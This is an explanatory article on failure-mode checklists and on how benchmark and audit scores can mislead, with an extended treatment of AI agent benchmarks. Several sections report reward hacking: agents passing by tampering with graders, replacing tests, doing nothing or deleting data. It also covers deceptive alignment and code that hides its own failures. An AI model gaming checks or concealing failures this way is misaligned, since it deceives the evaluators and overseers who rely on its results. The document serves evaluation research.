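# Failure-mode checklists as a measurement tool: what a score shows, what it misses, and how compliance becomes symbolic

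## What is a failure-mode checklist, and what is it asked to measure?

A failure-mode checklist is a list of ways something can go wrong, with a rule for marking each one as present or prevented. Pilots use them before take-off, engineers use them while designing, and programmers use them when reviewing each other's code. In artificial intelligence (AI), researchers and auditors use them to grade models' writing, find faults in the tests used to evaluate models, and compare AI companies' safety policies. People often combine the marks into a single number, then treat it as a measure of something much broader than the list, such as whether a model is fit for office work or whether a company has its risks under control.

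### The basic terms

Flaps are hinged panels on an aircraft's wings that give extra lift at low speed, and an airliner's crew normally extends them before take-off. Taking off with the flaps retracted is a *failure mode*, a specific way in which a take-off can go wrong. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a military standard, defines the term as "the manner by which a failure is observed" and has separate entries for the cause and the effect. Here the cause might be a radio call that interrupted the crew, and the effect might be that the aircraft cannot climb.

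The entry "flaps" on the crew's list is an *item*. One pilot reads it out, the other checks the handle and the indicator and replies with the setting, and the item passes if the setting is right for that day's weight and runway. A *score* is a number that combines the item results. Pilots don't need a score, because a single failed item is reason enough to stay on the ground, but a training captain could produce one by watching fifty crews and counting their correct items. An *assurance claim* is a statement that something is acceptably safe under stated conditions, made so that other people can rely on it. Here, the claim is that the aircraft is ready to take off safely at this weight and on this runway.

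A *false pass* occurs when a checklist item passes even though the failure is present. On Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, the second officer called "flaps" and the first officer gave the proper reply, "fifteen fifteen green light". The flaps were not extended, and the Boeing 727 crashed shortly after lifting off from Dallas-Fort Worth. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA, reports that investigators timed the exchanges on the cockpit recording and found less than a second between challenge and reply, which left little time to check a control or move it.

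### A memory aid, a prompt for discussion and an instrument of judgement

Degani and Wiener give eight objectives for a flight-deck checklist. Several concern helping pilots recall the steps and work through the panels in a sensible order. Others concern the crew as a team, whose members are supposed to check one another. The last is to serve as a "quality control tool" with which airline managers and government regulators can supervise pilots. It helps to distinguish the three uses behind these objectives, because people often write a checklist for one use and then rely on it for another.

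A checklist used as a memory aid is for the person doing the work. The US aviation rule that Degani and Wiener cite requires a procedure that keeps crew members from having to rely on memory. Such a list should be short, and it can leave out whatever a competent person never forgets. In their code review guide, *Effective Technical Reviews*, IBM engineers Ballentine and Farchi (2024) recommend six to ten items chosen for the concerns of the particular review. They warn that a list of a hundred items will go unused.

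A checklist used as a prompt for discussion gets people talking when they might otherwise assume that they understand each other. Wessing (2016), in *Towards a Systematic Development Process of Optimization Methods*, offers a ten-point list for the first meeting between a client with a technical problem and the specialist who is to solve it. One point is for everyone present to introduce themselves, an idea Wessing took from the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. Others call for a written description of each goal and constraint. Nobody can fail such a list in the way a flight crew can fail the "flaps" item, and using it successfully produces a shared understanding and some notes, which give an evaluator little to count.

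The remaining use of a checklist is to judge work. Regulators, customers and readers of league tables did not see the work being done, so they infer its quality from the marks alone.

A checklist that works well as a memory aid may be a poor measurement tool. A memory aid works by making somebody look, but an outsider has only the spoken reply or the tick to go on. Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights, about 140 hours of flying, and often saw the pilot at the controls give the right reply as soon as the challenge came, without checking the item. Some pilots habitually gave every reply first and only then went back to see whether the replies were true. A crew that checks afterwards is much safer than one that never checks, but the record of replies would be the same for both.

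Checklist wording that works as a reminder can still be too vague to serve as evidence. Many airline checklists accepted "set" or "checked" as a reply. One pilot reported to NASA's incident-reporting system that a tired crew had left the speed markers at their landing values, glanced at them, and answered "checked and set". They noticed the error during the take-off run. Degani and Wiener recommended that pilots call out the actual value wherever possible, which helps the crew and lets anyone listening compare it with the instruments.

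The choice of items also depends on who the list is for. Someone who writes a list for a skilled colleague picks the things that skilled people forget. An outsider needs the list to include the failures that matter, whether or not anyone is likely to forget them. This tends to make the list longer, and Ballentine and Farchi expect people to ignore long lists.

The motives for answering honestly differ too. Pilots who give false answers to a private reminder mainly endanger the people on board, including themselves. When an outsider uses the ticks to decide whether to approve the work, people have a reason to want the tick itself. The list can then fall under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for it. Ballentine and Farchi describe a mild form of this in software teams that hold reviews only to "check the box" so that a developer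 can move on to the next task. They expect little benefit from such reviews, and add that even a serious review can show only that the reviewers found no errors.

### From the cockpit to the FMEA worksheet

Degani and Wiener suppose that the first aviation checklist came from a conscientious pilot who could no longer keep all the steps in mind. US Air Service lists from 1920 included advice not to trust any altitude instrument. The 1943 checklist for the B-32 bomber is very similar in concept and design to that of an airliner built decades later. Checklists spread through practical experience, with little research behind them. Wiener testified to investigators of a 1987 crash at Detroit, which also followed a take-off without flaps, that he knew of no human factors research on how to design a checklist.

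Engineers came to failure modes by a different road. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) began as a US military procedure in 1949, and the 1980 standard is a later version of it. The analysts first write down what will count as a failure, in terms of measurable performance and its limits, and decide how far down into the parts they will go. They then take the parts one at a time. For each part they record:

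- the ways in which it can fail, and the causes;
- the effect on the part itself, on the assembly above it and on the whole system;
- how an operator or a maintenance crew would find out;
- a severity class, from catastrophic down to minor.

For example, a leaking seal in a brake line lowers the pressure in one hose. As a result, one wheel does not brake, which makes the aircraft drift sideways on landing.

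The Department of Defense's first stated purpose for the exercise was to identify catastrophic and critical failures early enough to design them out. It also acknowledged that the most common complaint about the method was its limited use in improving designs, because analysts finished too late or worked apart from the designers. The standard did not apply to software.

In the form that became familiar in the car industry, the worksheet has three columns of ratings, usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence (O) is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection (D) runs the opposite way from what its name suggests: a 10 means that hardly anyone would catch the failure before it did harm. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number:

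RPN = S × O × D

The product ranges from 1 to 1,000 and is meant to rank failure modes so that engineers address the highest numbers first. It is not a probability or an estimate of expected damage.

An example in Quality Digest (2020) shows how the ranking can go wrong. One failure mode has ratings of S = 10, O = 8 and D = 3, and another has S = 3, O = 8 and D = 10. Both multiply to 240. Inspectors will catch most cases of the first failure, but the ones that escape can kill. The second will reach customers often and annoy them slightly. Manufacturers knew about this problem and had a separate rule that any severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever the product of the ratings. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), the trade body behind the American manual, suggested in the fourth edition that companies not use this product as their primary means of assessing risk, a change listed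 in AIAG (2008). AIAG (2019) and its German counterpart later replaced the number with tables of "action priority", which give severity the most weight.

### Checklists reach AI

Both traditions had entered AI auditing by 2020, when *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) combined them in a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems before launch. At the time, many organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but few had a method for telling whether a product met them. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed treating a risk as a failure to achieve one of the declared principles, so that they could use FMEA. As far as they knew, nobody had yet applied FMEA to the ethical risks of AI products in large-scale use.

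Raji and colleagues worked through two invented cases. For a tool that screens reports of child abuse, a false alarm might separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case might leave a child injured or dead. For a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, the failures affect people who smile differently, including some autistic people. The audit also included a checklist, but it only listed the documents that should exist before the audit could begin. Raji and colleagues advised against yes/no questions, which can turn a checklist into a box-ticking exercise, and preferred to have engineers describe how they assess ethical risk. Such descriptions are more informative than ticks but much harder to turn into a score.

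Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that AI developers might use against catastrophic risks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) They described checklists as standardised questionnaires, useful for delegating routine risk decisions. Microsoft and a European Union expert group, among others, had already published checklists for assessing the social impact of AI systems. Koessler and Schuett "encouraged" checklists but "strongly recommended" grids that plot the likelihood of a risk against its consequences.

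FMEA is still in use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets out an "AI-FMEA" that links failures in data, models, tools and organisations to their typical causes, the signs that could reveal them, and the controls that might contain them. Its failure modes extend well beyond software and include unclear rules about whom to alert when something goes wrong.

### What AI checklists score, and what their readers want to know

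AI checklists now score three different kinds of object. Some score a model's output. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gives models 70 office requests about spreadsheets and grades the answers on 791 yes/no criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Some score an evaluation. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), scores tests of AI agents. Others score an organisation's practices or documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria and gave them scores between 8% and 34%.

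Whatever a checklist assesses, each item records something the assessor can observe, but the person reading the score usually wants to know about something the assessor cannot. When the checklist is applied to documents, for example, the assessor can see whether a policy contains a commitment to pause development under certain conditions, but the reader wants to know whether the company would really pause with a competitor close behind. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that their criteria test for the presence of a commitment rather than its quality.

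An assessor of model outputs can at least examine the output itself. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) includes the instructions for a language-model grader, which receives a response and the description of a "pitfall" and must reply only "present" or "not present". The response earns credit if the verdict is "not present". A response can therefore earn credit by doing nothing. By Garre and colleagues' counts, a blank answer would satisfy 263 of their 791 criteria, because it commits none of the named errors and triggers none of the conditions. They guard against this by including in every task at least one criterion that requires content, and by refusing partial credit in the ranking. Even so, a pass covers only one answer to one request, and an employer thinking of letting a model handle the accounts needs to know how it would do on the next thousand.

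The gap is widest for failures that a system might conceal. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) works through an FMEA entry for "deceptive alignment", in which a model seems to share its developers' aims during training while pursuing others. The cause is a training process that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. The severity is catastrophic, the occurrence is low but above zero, and the chance of detection is extremely low because of the nature of the failure. An analyst can record such a failure on an FMEA worksheet and ask for a design change. The 1980 military standard has a term, "undetectable failure", for a failure mode that an operator has no means of noticing. A checklist item with only two possible marks can't record that a failure is undetectable. An assessor who looks for deception and sees none will mark the item as passed, even if the model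 is successfully deceiving everyone.

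## How is a principle turned into items, and what do the items find?

Hidden deception is an unusually hard thing to put on a checklist. Most failures leave some trace, and much of the work of writing an item is deciding what trace to look for and how much of it should count as a pass. The work has five steps:

1. State the principle as a condition that could turn out to be false.
2. List the ways in which it could be false.
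3. For each of these, find something an assessor could observe.
4. Write a pass rule that names the evidence the assessor must see.
5. Try the item on some good cases and some bad ones, to check that it tells them apart.

### An example: "a human can stop the system in time"

"Humans should oversee AI systems" is a popular principle, but it is hard to violate, because even a person who glances at a screen once a week is overseeing the system in some sense. "A human can stop the system in time" is more definite, but "in time" still needs a number, which depends on how quickly the system can do harm.

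Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the bank holds each payment for ten minutes before sending it. Once the payment is sent, the money is hard to recover. The condition is then that, whenever the agent is running, somebody can halt it and cancel a wrong payment within ten minutes of the order.

Walking through a successful stop helps identify the ways this condition could be false. Somebody has to be watching, with enough information to recognise a bad payment, enough time to act, and the authority to halt the agent. The stop command also has to work. If any of these is missing, the condition is false.

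| Failure mode | How it could happen here | Pass rule and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is watching | The agent runs all night, but the accounts staff go home at six | The rota has a name for every hour in the agent's run log, and the person on duty answered an unannounced call within two minutes |
| Too little information | The screen gives the supplier's name but not the bank account | Using the normal screen, the operator spots at least nine of ten planted payments to the wrong account |
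| Too little time | Alerts arrive in a batch every fifteen minutes | System logs put less than ten minutes between the planted error and the halt |
| No authority | A clerk must ask the finance director first | The written instructions let the clerk halt the agent, and in the drill the clerk did so without asking anyone |
| The stop command does not work | The command closes the agent's window, but the payment queue keeps running | The bank's records contain no payment from the agent after the command |

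Somebody has to choose the thresholds in the table, such as nine payments out of ten, before the assessment, because an assessor who chooses afterwards can usually find a threshold that the system meets.

The item "an oversight process exists" is weak because a company could pass it just by producing a document, even if all five failures in the table were present. A much stronger item is "in the last drill the operator halted the system within the stated limit; log attached". A company passes that only if everything needed for a stop was in place at the same time, at least on the day of the drill.

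A drill can still give a misleading result. If the company announces it in advance, the operator will be watching for the planted payment. If that payment is a million pounds to "Test Ltd", catching it is little evidence that anyone would spot a subtle error. A failed drill also doesn't show what went wrong, so the separate items are worth keeping for finding the fault.

Trying the item on known cases can expose a loose pass rule. An engineer could disable the stop command in a test copy of the system and run the drill again. If the operator presses the button and writes "halted at 14:07" in the log, and the assessor accepts the entry as evidence, a broken system has passed. The rule should require the bank's records instead. The item also needs a trial on a working system, in case it is so strict that nothing can pass.

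### Breaking a law into items

Items can start from a legal text that others have already agreed on. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which are used where failures could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks these duties into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities.

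They named seven of the requirements after an EU expert group's principles, such as transparency and human oversight. They added four more for duties that the principles only partly covered: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. They then looked for an established way to check each sub-requirement, mainly in international standards, an auditors' manual and EU data protection law. Where these sources did not give enough technical detail, they used the research literature.

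Buscemi and colleagues label each activity as a "test", which measures how a system behaves, or a "control", which examines processes, safeguards or documents. Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests, and all seven for human oversight are controls. One of the seven, checking that oversight mechanisms are "defined and documented", is close to the weak item above. Another is confirming that a human operator can take control of the system "at any time during operation". This condition could be false, but it has no time limit and doesn't specify what evidence would settle it.

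Even in some of the tests, the assessor only checks whether someone else did a test. For stress testing, the assessor has to find out whether the system "has been exposed to extreme loads or edge cases", so on a literal reading, a system that collapsed under the load would pass.

Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a real system, in development with the Swedish truck maker Scania, that detects cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. Two of the entries are on the right topic but answer an easier question than the one in the original item. The item on manual override is about operation, when a truck may be on the road, but the entry says that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions and correct its labels "during development". The item on informed consent is about telling users that they are dealing with AI and letting them refuse, but the entry is about consent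 to collecting vehicle data for research.

This was an early trial, and many of the entries are plans for what the developers should do. Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a starting point for others to adapt. Its main strength is that anyone can trace an item back to the article of the law behind it and argue about whether the item captures what the article requires. But laws often include little about how people fail to meet the duties they set, so a checklist writer needs other sources for that.

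### Incidents, experts and theory

Past incidents are the most obvious source of checklist items. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, started from reported cases of "reward hacking", in which an AI agent raises its score on a test without doing the task. They grouped the root causes into eight classes. In one, the agent shares an environment with the program that grades it, so it can interfere with the grading. In another, the agent can reach the answers. Wang and colleagues turned the classes into 30 yes/no questions for people who build benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems.

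An incident proves that the failure is possible and supplies a bad case for testing the item. Wang and colleagues checked that their eight classes covered every incident in their review. That is a reasonable test of the classification, but it can't reveal failures that haven't happened yet or that nobody noticed.

Experts can add failures that have never appeared in an incident report, but they are expensive, and different reviewers notice different things. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. Human engineers and AI agents reviewed the same suspicious tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement in the agents' review. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that let incomplete solutions pass, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The engineers were also more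 likely to find several problems in one task.

Theory can suggest where to look for failures before anyone has seen one. If the theory is wrong, assessors may look in the wrong places, but they can also use the items to test the theory.

### AIRA: fifteen checks from one hypothesis

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) derives a checklist for AI-written code from a hypothesis about training. AI models learn to write code partly from human ratings, and a program that runs but returns a slightly wrong result may get a better rating than one that crashes. Parris suggests that this teaches models to write code that hides its own failures.

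AIRA requires a program's outputs to truthfully reflect whether it has succeeded or failed. Parris listed 15 ways code might violate this condition. For example, a function might fail to save some data and report "ok" anyway. A program might catch every error and carry on as if nothing had happened, or start as normal even though one of its start-up steps failed. Code like this can work perfectly until something goes wrong, so ordinary tests may miss the problem.

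Each check is marked pass, fail or unknown. To record a fail, the reviewer must give the file, the line number and a description. A scanning program handles 13 of the checks. The other two, including whether anyone can trace an output to its source, stay at "unknown" until a human has reviewed them. Parris recommends treating an unknown as a provisional fail in code where safety or compliance depends on the answer. This avoids the problem with two-mark items.

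Parris first ran the scanner on six business systems that developers were building with AI help. It produced 4,120 findings, but the hypothesis had come from working with these systems, so they were not an independent test of it. Parris then compared AI-written and human-written files from public projects. In a pilot with 300 of each, the AI files had about 1.3 times as many serious findings. Among the TypeScript files, however, the human-written ones had more, largely because one file accounted for 22 of their 32 serious findings.

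A stricter comparison used 955 AI files and 955 human-written files, matched by language and size, with at most four human-written files from any one project. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each, compared with 0.242 for the human-written files. The AI files had more in all three languages.

Much of the support came from one check, on code that swallows errors, which 263 AI files and 185 human files failed. Another check, on safety measures that are weaker outside the live system, had 23 AI failures and 13 human ones. Three other checks showed little difference. Human code did worse on unsupervised background tasks, with 96 failures to AI code's 80. The results therefore support the hypothesis fairly well on the fault it predicts most directly, but much less well across the whole list.

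It is also unclear whether human ratings are the cause. Parris proposes comparing models before and after training on those ratings, which would be a much more direct test. Some of the patterns the scanner counts may also be deliberate choices by the programmer. Comparing AI code with human code shows which has more of the patterns, but not how often a flagged pattern is a real fault. Measuring that would require running the checks on code whose faults are already known.

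The same gap makes another of Parris's results hard to interpret. The scanner marked 22 checks as failed across three files, and a language model reviewing the same files passed 17 of them. Parris takes this as a sign that AI reviewers overlook the same failures that AI programmers hide, but it could also mean that the scanner flags too much.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has been tested more directly. Zhu and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent's work is harder to grade than a multiple-choice answer because the result may be a rewritten program or a changed database.

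They began with two conditions:

- *Task validity*: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- *Outcome validity*: the grader reports success if and only if the agent really completed the task.

Each "if and only if" can fail in two directions, which gives four basic kinds of failure. An agent may complete the task through a shortcut without having the ability, or have the ability but fail because the task is impossible. The grader may accept bad work or reject good work.

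To turn these into specific items, Zhu and colleagues studied 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. They combined good practices from these benchmarks with earlier reports of faults, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks. They give sources for nearly every item. The checklist has 43 items: 10 on tasks, 20 on outcomes and 13 on how developers report their results. Assessors use only the outcome items that fit the benchmark's grading method.

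Two of the items test a benchmark on cases where the right result is known. One requires an "oracle solver", a program that supplies a correct solution, which the benchmark should accept. The other requires developers to report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues judged that six of the ten benchmarks they assessed had an oracle solver or an acceptable equivalent, and that only GAIA had reported a trivial agent's result.

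Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had reporting gaps. These counts don't measure how much the flaws affect scores, so Zhu and colleagues designed experiments to confirm the flaws and measure their effect. For SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, they used measurements from earlier work.

τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In some airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. But an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returned empty responses, and it scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An agent that simply printed out all the data scored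 40%.

SWE-Lancer, which uses real freelance programming jobs, was flagged on the item about keeping agents away from the answers. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace them without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% this way without completing any jobs. SWE-Lancer still passed the item on describing steps to prevent flaws, because its developers had chosen a type of test meant to make cheating harder.

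Some of the other errors were smaller, and one went in the opposite direction:

- KernelBench tests whether models can write code for graphics chips. It varied the numbers it fed into the code but not their arrangement in memory, and this inflated the rate of correct solutions by about 31 percentage points.
- WebArena tests agents on websites and uses a language model for some of the grading. One task was to work out the total time for a walk and a drive, and the correct answer was 63 minutes. An agent gave 45 minutes and 8 minutes, and the grader accepted it. Problems with grading raised scores by between 1.4% and 5.2%.
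- OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks. Some of its tasks used live websites, which had changed since the benchmark came out. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser and lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

τ-bench and WebArena both failed the item on answers that are too easy to guess. The checklist gives each of them the same zero, although the error was 38 points on τ-bench's airline tasks and about 5 at most on WebArena. The list told Zhu and colleagues where to look, and they needed the experiments to find out how much was wrong.

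Measuring an error also requires some idea of its direction. BIRD, another of the ten benchmarks, tests whether models can turn a question into a database query. In a recheck of 500 tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that 11.65% of the reference answers were wrong. As an example of good reporting, they give a formula for the expected true success rate, where e is the error rate and p₀ is the observed score:

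true rate = e + (1 − 2e) × p₀

The formula adjusts an observed score of 60% to about 58%. It works if a "pass" is as likely to be wrong as a "fail", which seems doubtful here. A wrong reference answer will usually make the grader reject correct work, and will make it accept incorrect work only when the model makes a matching mistake. The true rate could well be higher than 60%.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which several of them had helped build. The benchmark measures whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. For one kind of attack, the grader searched the database's log for a command that causes a delay. The command could appear in the log without having run, so agents could pass by including it anywhere in their request. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

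When they tried the oracle-solver item, they found another fault. Agents passed one type of attack every time because they could reach the target server directly, without breaking into anything. Closing this shortcut lowered the agents' success rate by 10%. Zhu and colleagues put the overall correction to CVE-Bench at 33 percentage points and say that cybersecurity experts confirmed it. This is probably the best evidence that the checklist is useful to developers, though it helped that the people using it knew the benchmark well.

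### Passes that did not hold up

The experiments followed up on failed items. The assessment usually based a pass on the benchmark's own paper or the design of its software. Zhu and colleagues are also inconsistent on at least one item. They say in their main text that WebArena's developers had not validated their language-model grader, but in the detailed assessment they pass WebArena on that item because its developers had measured the grader's accuracy.

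SWE-bench Verified passed all ten items on task validity. It consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and a solution must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing the faulty ones. Zhu and colleagues found no way for an agent to access the answers and described the evaluation process as secure.

Wang and colleagues later built an automated tool to look for ways to cheat on ten benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, nine lines of code made the tests report success for almost any submission. The tool got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. GAIA had also passed Zhu and colleagues' security items, but *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that a program that solved nothing scored about 98% on it.

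SWE-bench Verified had also passed the item on whether its tasks were solvable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems turned out to have faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Because OpenAI chose hard problems to audit, this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the audit still found serious faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

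One of these problems shows how an item can pass for the wrong reason. According to the bug report, a program needed to recognise a certain kind of label in Python code. The hidden tests also required a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the report, so a programmer could fix the bug properly and still fail. Zhu and colleagues had accepted the original programmers' fixes as an oracle solver, and these passed because the tests had been supplied with them. A better trial would have included a correct solution by someone who had never seen the original.

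SWE-bench tests could be too lenient as well. One bug involved missing values in a pair of data columns, but the test covered only rows where both values were missing, so a faulty fix that couldn't handle a single missing value passed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such errors gave 24% of the top 50 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard the wrong rank.

The checklist did better on contamination, which happens when a model sees the test problems during training. Zhu and colleagues had marked SWE-bench Verified down for not stating any protection against it. OpenAI later found that its own models and those from Anthropic and Google could all reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory.

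Researchers have since repaired several of the benchmarks. UIUC Kang Lab, the research group behind the checklist, runs a software repository called *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. It includes a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38% on τ-bench and another for the 13 broken OSWorld tasks. Wang and colleagues used their tool to alternately attack and patch benchmarks. Within three rounds, the tool could no longer find a way to cheat on their patched versions of WebArena and OSWorld.

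In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

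## Can a tick be trusted, and can ticks be added up?

An assessor could follow the Agentic Benchmark Checklist honestly and still wrongly mark SWE-bench Verified as passing the check for solvable tasks. When the check itself is faulty, repeating the assessment carefully gives the same wrong result.

### Checks that pass when there is nothing to check

For *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) built a catalogue of 69 small jobs for AI agents in fields such as law, finance, medicine and software. In each job, an agent works on some files until a "gate", a separate program that checks the result, accepts them. One job was to repair a set of accounts. The gate required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty file meets both conditions, because its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions to categorise. The agent could pass by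 deleting the accounts. Its instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not check for that.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a gate *vacuous*, meaning that the condition it checks is true even when the work is missing or empty. Any rule about "all records" has this problem, because it holds whenever there are no records. The remedy is to require that the work exists, preferably in some minimum amount. For the accounts, the repaired gate checks the work against a list of the original transactions and fails it if any are missing.

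Reviewers tend to miss this fault because each line of the check correctly states what the work should be like. Sometimes the check has nothing to test because of how it searches. Another gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched the document for citations to the known law reports named in a reference file and checked each one it found. An invented citation to a report outside the file never came up in the search, so the gate passed the document.

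To see how common such faults were, Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged work that the gates had accepted, for example by emptying a file. Before running the gates, they decided which damaged versions counted as bad, so that a gate's verdict could not affect the label. They found 47 faults in gates that had already passed review and gone out to users. In 20 cases the gate accepted bad work, and in 14 more it still did so after a partial repair. In 11 cases the gate reported that it could not run when it should have failed the work. In the other two it rejected good work.

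After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 bad versions. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not treat this as proof of quality, because they had used the same kinds of damage to guide the repairs. They stopped changing the gates and tried a new kind of damage that kept a file's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of the 60 versions damaged this way, or 23.3%.

Three of the 14 were documents with headings and nothing underneath. The team had already fixed this fault in a gate for operations manuals, which had accepted seven headings with no text, but not in three similar gates. As a result, a data processing agreement could pass with all its clause headings and no clauses.

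The 23.3% covers one team's gates and one kind of damage, so it is not an estimate for checklists in general. Even labelling the bad versions was difficult. The first count was 21 of 67, but seven of those 21 actually met their requirement. For example, one job was to remove fixed pauses from some tests, and emptying the tests does that.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also searched the 2,811 tests of their own software and found 14 that could pass even when there was nothing to test. Three were security tests, including one checking that no tool accepts a file path. All three still passed after the team disabled every tool. One author had written one of the 14 that same day, after spending the day fixing the same fault elsewhere.

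A check can also fail because the person or program under assessment supplies the answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this *self-attestation*. One of their tests for an installer used a stand-in for the user's computer that allowed every installation. Many real computers don't, so the installer failed on them while the test kept passing. Requiring the work to exist doesn't help, because it already does. The assessor needs a source that the subject does not control, such as the bank's records in the payment agent's drill.

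### When an audit is the faulty check

Audits of benchmarks are checks too, and Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented how their own went wrong. They were using a common method for finding out whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. The auditor edits the questions and watches the score. A change of layout should make little difference, and on many benchmarks a change of substance should make a large one. Li and colleagues tried this with two small open models and five safety benchmarks, using 200 questions from each. They found five failure modes in their software:

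- *Edits that do nothing.* One edit should have relabelled the answer options, but the scoring program never read the new labels. On two benchmarks the edit had no effect in 100% of cases. A reader would have seen a steady score and concluded that the model was robust to changes of layout.
- *Answers that the software cannot read.* On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, a pattern-matching program could find an answer in only 44% of one model's responses. It marked the other 56% wrong.
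- *Scoring that breaks the benchmark's rules.* CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The software treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness when the model had almost always preferred the stereotype.
- *Margins of error that ignore pairing.* Each edited question belongs with its original, but the software resampled the two sets separately, which made the margin of error unreliable.
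- *Scores with two opposite readings.* BBQ tests for social bias, and a fair model should give the same answer when the question mentions a different group. One model's answers did not change at all. That could be fairness, but the model scored 0.34 on questions with three options, about what it would get by guessing.

The evidence for the fourth failure mode is the weakest because it comes from an old run with a model outside the main audit. The others visibly affected the results, or would have if nobody had looked further. Li and colleagues introduced one of them while repairing an earlier error. It made the measured effect of layout changes exactly zero, and they noticed only when they inspected the model's raw probabilities. They recommend that auditors publish a log of every fault they find, with the score before and after each repair.

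### Changing the evidence

A simple way to test a checklist item is to make its evidence false and see whether the verdict changes. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, did this with checklists for the work of AI agents. A language model reads the log of what an agent did and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". It should abstain when the log lacks enough evidence to decide.

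Qin and colleagues took 218 items that the judge had marked "yes" and identified the evidence that had decided each verdict. They replaced that evidence everywhere it appeared in the log with a plausible but wrong value, then ran the judge again. The verdict changed to "no" for 73.5% of the items, and to "no" or "abstain" for 78.1%.

That leaves about 48 items that still passed. They may not all be false passes, since the log may have had other support for some, but each needs a closer look. The test takes little effort and also works on human assessors. If somebody changes the date of the last safety drill from this year to 2009 and the assessor still ticks "drills are up to date", the tick was not based on the date. The method's weakness is that somebody has to know which evidence should decide the item.

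### Agreement between assessors

A more familiar test is to have two people mark the same items independently. Their percentage agreement can be misleading, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree on most items even if neither has checked them.

Suppose two assessors each mark 200 items and each pass 160 of them. Both pass 145, both fail 25, and they disagree about 30, so they agree on 85%. If they had instead passed 80% of items at random, they would both pass an item 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

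κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

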